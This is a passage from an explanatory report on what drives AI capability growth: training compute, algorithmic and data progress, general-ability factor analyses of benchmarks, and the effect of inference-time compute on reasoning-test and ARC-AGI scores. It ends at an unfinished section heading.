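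Training data largely determines where those strengths lie. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different mixtures of text can perform differently on the same test. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss tracks capability well when the training data stays the same, even if researchers change the model's size, its design or the way it divides text into tokens. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with identical loss performed quite differently on tests.

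The average of many tests is easier to predict than any one of them, since the oddities of single tests partly cancel out.

### Whether models have one general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor explains the pattern. Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

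They begin with the correlations between tests, then look for the single weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of the variation that this sum captures is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With twelve unrelated tests, the share is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 54 per cent, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 100 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests. Four unrelated tests give 25 per cent, so it is risky to compare percentages from studies that used different numbers of tests.

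*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was the largest early study of this kind. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered common sense, arithmetic, reading, law, medicine and other subjects. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

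This means only that models' scores on different tests rise and fall together more closely than people's do, not that models are more generally intelligent. Some of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of benchmark questions without tiring, so chance affects its score less than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also all in text, while human test batteries usually include shapes and spatial puzzles. Adding these would probably lower the correlations.

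Later studies of other models and tests give similar figures. One factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), though up to three are detectable, and 75 per cent across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. The findings are compatible, since abilities can be distinct and still strongly related.

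A more recent challenge comes from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, who asked whether the general factor has changed over time. Krakauer sorted models by release date and analysed each group on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share explained by one factor |
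|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last group contains the first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while every laboratory was taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and weakened when they began to specialise.

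The fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence, because it comes from four models on four tests, too few even to run Krakauer's significance test. A fall from 92 to 77 per cent, on five tests with seven models in each group, has better support. But that comparison ends in September 2024, so reasoning models cannot have caused it. Krakauer also found no statistically reliable second factor in any group large enough to check. Another possible cause is that the tests had become too easy. When most models score near the top, the remaining differences are partly luck, which is unrelated from one test to the next, so the correlations would fall even if the models were no more specialised than before.

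The general factor, whatever its exact strength, may reflect a single underlying capacity that some models have more of. It could also be a side effect of release dates, since newer models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this second explanation by removing the trend over time from each score and repeating the analysis. For 19 models on five tests, the share explained by one factor fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress over time accounts for only part of the factor.

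Model size could have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is partly a stand-in for size. As further support, Kearns reports that one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, but that it split into two factors of 41 and 36 per cent in a statistical model that included size and allowed for S-shaped scores. However, a version that allowed for S-shaped scores but left out size produced almost the same split, so the split was probably due to the handling of the scores rather than the addition of size.

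A factor that mostly tracks model size is a nuisance for Kearns, who wanted to isolate particular skills, but it is roughly what we should expect if compute raises general ability. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of compute because it leaves out the number of training tokens, so some of the correlation that remained after Kearns adjusted for size may still be due to compute.

Shared training data is the hardest explanation to rule out. Nearly all the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general capacity, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests draw on some of the same ones. A language model might pick up thousands of separate facts and techniques from the web. A larger or longer-trained model would pick up more of them and improve on every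 test at once, just as it would if it had a single improving capacity.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models show intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems that are new to them, or achievement, meaning what they have learned. Most of the tests in these studies cannot separate the two, because the questions resemble material that is common on the internet.

The general factor summarizes well how models differ, but there is little evidence that it corresponds to a single mechanism inside them. It doesn't need to in order to measure how compute affects general ability, just as a price index can measure inflation without a single cause behind all price increases.

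Ilić and Gignac made a first attempt at that measurement, using parameter count. It had a correlation of 0.54 with general ability, so a linear fit accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation between models. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then climbed slowly up to 80 billion. They describe this pattern as diminishing returns. A curve of roughly this shape would also appear if every tenfold increase in size brought the same gain, because on a linear axis the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion is much shorter than the distance from 8 billion to 80 billion.

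### How much ability ten times the compute adds

The best available estimate that uses compute itself comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They needed a scale that covers both old and new models, which rarely take the same tests. A benchmark that is hard enough for GPT-5 would give GPT-2 a score of zero, and one that suits GPT-2 would give GPT-5 nearly full marks. Ho's team linked such benchmarks through the models in between, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is another S-curve:

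score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability score. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is large if its questions are about equally hard. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho's team put it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading.

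On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The team repeated the fit 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, but the typical result hardly changed.

A single number predicts most scores well but not all. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a test of repairing software and worse on one of working out where a photograph was taken. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in much the same data and found one he called "Claudiness", being good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. Developers might also train their models to do well on famous benchmarks. Ho's team compared benchmarks whose results the large developers advertise with benchmarks they don't mention. Models scored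 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Neither compute nor release date enters into the capability scores, so the team could test afterwards whether compute predicts them. It does, and the relationship is close to a straight line when they plot capability against the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much a model gains from compute. The number b covers everything else that affects ability, including better algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team compared models from the same family, which share a training method. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

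When two models share the same b, it cancels out, and the gain depends only on the ratio of their compute:

gain = k × ln(compute ratio)

Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, which is 0.168 times the natural logarithm of 10 (2.303). This gain equals roughly eight months of progress at the yearly rate of 0.55. A hundred times the compute adds 0.77 units.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of 0.39 would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 60, and a score of 90 per cent to about 93. The team also related capability to the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. By that conversion, a gain of 0.39 corresponds to completing tasks about four times as long. The conversion is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing models that differ in much more than compute.

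The same equation can run backwards. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5. To gain that much from compute alone, OpenAI would have needed e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28 times as much. The answer varies a great deal with the choice of family:

| Family | k | Gain from ten times the compute | Compute needed to gain 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 22 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 16 times |
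| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 106 times |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 28 times |

Ho's team distrusted the low value for Llama 3.1 and could not explain it. It might mean that compute brings smaller gains in newer and larger models, but four models are too few to tell. The comparison is also biased, because the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models trained on almost the same number of tokens, so nearly all the extra compute went into size. A family in which the data also grew might give a different k.

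Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure, instead of just three families, gives 0.22, which makes the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 equivalent to about 13 times the compute. The team trusted this estimate less, despite the larger sample, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A simple comparison therefore attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms.

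All these estimates assume that k is the same at every scale, which nobody has enough data to check. They also make improvement look cheaper than it is, because if each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, each gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

OpenAI did not build GPT-5 by multiplying GPT-4.5's training compute by 28. The largest models' training compute grows fivefold a year, so a 28-fold increase would take two years, but OpenAI released the two models less than six months apart. GPT-5 also got its score of 2.65 in a setting where it reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 does not do.

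A fivefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units. By this estimate, growing compute accounts for about half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year, while b rose by about 0.30 a year. Ho's team estimate that the rise in b corresponds to a roughly sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with a plausible range from no fall to fiftyfold.

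By the team's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a fifth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 4, released a month earlier. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 should have scored about 0.27 units lower than Grok 4, but it scored 0.14 higher. The other differences between the two models were therefore worth about 0.41 units, slightly more than the gain from ten times the compute.

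## How much of the progress comes from algorithms and data

GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with much less training compute, so it must have had other advantages. Researchers usually call such advantages algorithmic progress, although the term often covers better data as well as better network designs and training methods. This progress has greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. But the biggest known improvement in network design helps mainly in large training runs, so its effect is hard to separate from that of compute.

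### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for the importance of compute. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Most chess researchers tried to build in an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov relied on deep search. Similar success in Go came about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that in every case, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but progress then leveled off, and a method that made better use of cheaper computation overtook it.

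This history is evidence that compute can make up for crude methods, but it may not be a fair sample. Hanson's complaint about Moravec's examples applies here, since chess and speech were problems where processing power was an obvious limit. Sutton named only search and learning as methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is available, and people had to invent versions of them that work. A blind search through every program can also use unlimited compute, but it finds almost nothing useful. Even in computer vision, where Sutton says researchers threw out their older ideas, the networks kept convolution, a human design that applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

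In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) drew a bolder conclusion from GPT-3, which was largely an enlarged GPT-2 but could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. On this hypothesis, intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large scale. The strong version holds that once someone has found a design that scales, developers need only train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

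Both versions assume, among other things, a design that scales and a supply of diverse experience. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training to using a telescope, which captures an image only if there is something to see and the instrument adds little noise. A model needs a training objective that keeps bringing it closer to the data, and the data must be complex enough that a larger model does better, but still learnable. Branwen, who described progress in deep learning as compute plus data plus trial and error in a 2024 interview, would probably accept much of this. The disagreement is mostly about how much each factor contributed, which researchers have tried to measure.

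### Measuring an algorithm in units of compute

To compare algorithms with compute, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Both methods must reach the same result, such as the same loss. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is a factor of 4.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain for the whole field. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard texts. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to these results, assuming that each year had the same effect as multiplying the parameters and the tokens by fixed amounts. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.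 That is a 2.8-fold gain each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold, and they concluded that it had contributed more to the improvement than algorithms had.

Other estimates are higher, including the sixfold yearly gain from the 2025 study of benchmark scores, but all are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He also describes a serious weakness in the 2024 calculation, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the calculation could not separate their effects. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times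 slower.

Ho's own guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency each year also leads to an odd result. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, even though both models are transformers and their algorithms are not very different.

### Taking the improvements apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with one modern component replaced by an older one and measured how much more compute each model needed to perform as well. The components included the rule for adjusting parameters, the way the network represents word order, and the rescaling that keeps its internal numbers stable. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

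They also compared modern networks with the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can compare each token directly with earlier ones. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so their benefits partly overlapped. Including estimates from other studies for data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

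Gundlach's team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the gap between them grew. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. The team assumed a floor of 1.9 and fitted the rest of the loss with a power law:

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

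The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, the transformer needs about 1,700 times more compute and the LSTM about 31,000 times more. Each halving therefore widens the compute gap between them 18-fold. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

The other change whose value grows with scale is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar results at about 10^20 FLOP, but in larger runs Kaplan's rule allocates a growing share of compute to parameters that have too little training data.

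Gundlach's team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the budget of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think this gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their slopes.

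The total of 3,360 is very sensitive to its assumptions. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so even the largest was about 14,000 times smaller than the largest Llama. Training it took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves almost five orders of magnitude beyond that. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that much shorter extrapolations can be badly wrong. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25 per cent gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The figure for the Chinchilla rule depends on developers having followed Kaplan's formula closely, but for GPT-3's compute that formula gives about 500 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3 has.

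The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported. The two changes accounted for most of the gain in every one of the team's checks on the slopes, and a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

### Algorithms that need large compute

If the gain from a better algorithm depends on scale, progress can't be cleanly divided between compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer replaces a small LSTM with a large transformer. If the developer switches to the transformer first, at about 10^16 FLOP, the switch is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute. If the developer scales up first, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same switch is equivalent to using about 350 times as much. The final model is identical, but the algorithm's estimated contribution differs more than fortyfold.

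The measured speed of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow each year at the historical rate. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, it stays at a constant factor of two, because the design never changes. (The factor of two may itself be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7 to 20 and found that it grows with compute.)

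Developers with little compute have therefore gained much less from the same published ideas. Gundlach's team estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been equivalent to only a 20-fold increase in compute. Moore's law, under which chips double in computing power about every two years, gives a 32-fold increase over ten years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two simple models to show why this matters for forecasts. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, in matching units. Capability here is an index that would grow in proportion to compute if algorithms stood still. The usual model is:

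capability = A × T

An extreme alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. When both are 100, either model gives a capability of 10,000. If researchers then make the algorithms ten times better without adding compute, the usual model gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000 because there is too little compute to exploit the new algorithms. If compute then also rises tenfold, capability in the alternative model rises to a million. An economist who measured algorithmic progress by dividing capability by compute would record a tenfold improvement when compute rose, even though the algorithms had improved earlier.

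Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's results conclusively rule out the usual model, which seems too strong a claim for experiments on such small networks. They also point out that algorithmic progress may have depended on compute because compute was growing. Developers who expected larger machines every year had much more reason to look for algorithms that suit large machines than to perfect small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already try to do. Economists call this directed technical change. Past dependence on compute therefore doesn't prove that future algorithms will need more of it.

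### What better data changes

In most of these estimates, algorithmic progress includes anything that improves a model without adding compute, such as a better choice of training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the term misleading.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, measured the effects of data and model design separately. It trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, using newer data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and using newer model recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Using both was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, a third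 of the product of the two separate gains.

The study still treats work on model design as important, because much of it made larger training runs possible. In a big network, the adjustments made during training can grow out of control, or the chips can run out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. The original transformer could read them in principle, but its demand for memory would have left the chips almost idle. Later designs removed most of that problem. A small experiment that measures FLOP shows almost no benefit from such changes.

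Better data may also matter less in larger models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so junk crowds out useful material. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data. Even adding web pages with their words in random order helped the larger models in most cases. Mohri and colleagues suggest that related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear together in scrambled text.

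Repetition partly explains this, because a strict filter leaves so little text that a long training run has to reuse it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same reversal in models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the best 10 to 20 per cent of the data worked best in short training runs, but keeping 40 per cent worked better when training lasted twenty times as long. For language models, the returns from repeating data start to diminish after about four passes. One heavily filtered version of Common Crawl contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule.

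Filtering is still worthwhile for today's models. Mohri's team estimate that training on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. The estimate is another long extrapolation, since the team's samples contained at most 10 billion tokens. But it supports Sutton's view, because human judgement about which text is good may also lose its value as compute grows.

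Extra compute does much less to make up for text that is missing altogether. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed material on a chosen subject from the training data. The models' loss on that subject fell more slowly as compute increased, so the filtering set them back more at larger scales. If developers run short of text, they can generate more with existing models. Bengio and colleagues note that this suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

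Distillation can produce the largest savings in compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the student's training is counted. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103 per cent of the original compute, so the developer saves nothing on training until the same teacher has been used to train several students. Epoch AI points out that distillation helps other developers catch up with the best existing models but does not by itself produce a more capable one. Part of the measured progress in efficiency may therefore depend on compute that another developer has already used to train the teacher.

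### Compute for finding better algorithms

Developers also need compute to discover better algorithms and data. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Cunningham's team cite similar proportions for Chinese companies.

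Large experiments are useful because small ones can make an idea look better or worse than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on the training of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good on a small scale but not on a large one. Researchers can also underrate an idea like the transformer in a small test, where careful tuning of the older method could hide much of an eightfold advantage. Forethought argues that at present-day scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. On this view, extra compute can partly substitute for good scientific judgement. Still, the experiments of Gundlach's team were only slightly smaller than some that researchers originally used to explore these innovations, so finding valuable ideas does not always require huge amounts of compute.

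Whether experimental compute is a bottleneck depends on how well other inputs can replace it. A shortage of chips would matter little if extra researchers could get the same results by thinking harder and running fewer experiments, but if every idea needed a large test, the extra researchers would spend their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by looking at how AI companies' use of researchers and compute responded to changes in their relative cost, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham's team suggest giving research groups random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, which would be a much better test but an expensive one.

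AI systems can now do some AI research, which makes the question more pressing. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human researchers kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

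A rough calculation by Cunningham's team also found that, for AI research to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a 16-point rise, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Their figure is probably too high, though the effect of each point seems to be growing. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms can fully replace training compute, which Gundlach's results call into question.

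Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but he notes that by early 2026, models had improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. He attributes this mainly to better data. This weakens the case that progress always needs larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that progress can continue without more compute for experiments, because the world's stock of AI computing power was still growing about 3.3-fold a year, and developers could use their share of the new chips to test more ideas.

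## Compute spent while taking reasoning tests

A model can score higher without further training by doing more computation on each question. But each further gain takes more computation than the last, and the gains stop early if there is no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Three ways to spend more on a question

One way to spend more compute on a test is to reason for longer. By reading back its intermediate steps, a model can carry out a calculation too long for a single pass through the network. But each step can introduce an error. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it gets a 100-step argument right only 37 per cent of the time. Longer reasoning therefore mainly helps models that have learned to notice and correct their mistakes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also points out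 that models can take in only so much text and have trouble using all of a long passage.

A model can also attempt the same question many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Ten more attempts add 23 percentage points, and the ten after that add only 8. If the model can never find the answer, more attempts do not help.

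Something then has to pick out the right answer. For computer code and formal proofs, a program can do this. For other questions, the system can take a vote, which works if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. A vote among 100 attempts will be right less than 5 per cent of the time, so the extra compute makes the result much worse. A second model can check the answers instead, but its mistakes limit accuracy. If 1 per cent of attempts are right, and the checker passes all of those along with 5 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 17 per cent of the answers it passes are right, however many attempts the model makes.

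The third way is to use tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. Tools handle the parts of a task that the model does badly, so they stop improving results once the remaining errors lie elsewhere, for example in deciding what to calculate. They can also provide the missing check, since a program that crashes is plainly wrong.

Accuracy on a whole test often rises by about the same amount each time inference compute grows tenfold. Ellis-Mohr's team derive this pattern from a model of reasoning as a random path through learned skills, but there may be a simpler explanation. A model needs about ten attempts to solve a question it gets right one time in ten, and about a thousand for one it gets right one time in a thousand. If as many questions need between ten and a hundred attempts as need between a hundred and a thousand, and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts adds the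 same number of solved questions. Better training can also reduce the number of attempts needed. A model whose success rate on a question rises from one in a thousand to one in ten needs a hundredth as many.

### What larger budgets add

Many published scores come from runs that stop at a fixed number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much these limits affect scores. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs and could submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. In the other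 half, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
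| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain is about 6 points for each tenfold increase. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence about the value of compute, since their usual limits were already generous and the new ones were less than twice as high.

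The scoring was also lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether they were right and 9 when they were not. Programmers can get this kind of feedback from automatic tests, but examiners don't provide it.

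On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen's team divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one answer above the median score rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The single runs had got stuck, and without feedback every HealthBench run ended because a judging model found three answers in a row to be equivalent. The plateau therefore reflected how the test used its tokens, although a user would still need a way to pick the best of the ten answers.

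Limits on time or turns, and lost text, can flatten a curve in the same way. A plateau is better evidence about the model itself if it persists across fresh attempts, better feedback and different tools. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 stages, Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, probably because the later stages were too hard for it. The much stronger Mythos Preview also levelled off, but it had already completed most of the stages.

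Newer models made better use of large budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models never solved and succeeded more consistently. They gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, the three newest models tested did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress. Training and inference compute are partly complements, since a better-trained model gets more out of each extra token.

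### ARC-AGI and the price of a score

If a developer can buy a higher score with more compute, the score may no longer measure intelligence. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone never does. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. On this view, a program that needs a million practice puzzles is less intelligent than a child who needs three to reach the same score.

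Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scaling language models alone did little to raise scores, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent. That is about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the figure for Humanity's Last Exam. The rise from 5 to 76 per cent came from a model trained to reason at length, and OpenAI had included most of the public practice puzzles in its training.

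The contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles limits inference compute by requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score still rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four small Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. At the chips' 16-bit peak, that is at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Separate agents write programs to solve each puzzle and check them against the examples. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any one component. But the system runs on an open model with 176 billion parameters, so it also depends on the large amount of compute that someone else had already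 used to train that model.

Other systems solve ARC puzzles without pretraining on other data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. These results refute any claim that a respectable ARC score requires enormous compute. They are weaker evidence about general ability, because both systems were built for grid puzzles and neither can hold a conversation.

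### One model, two scores

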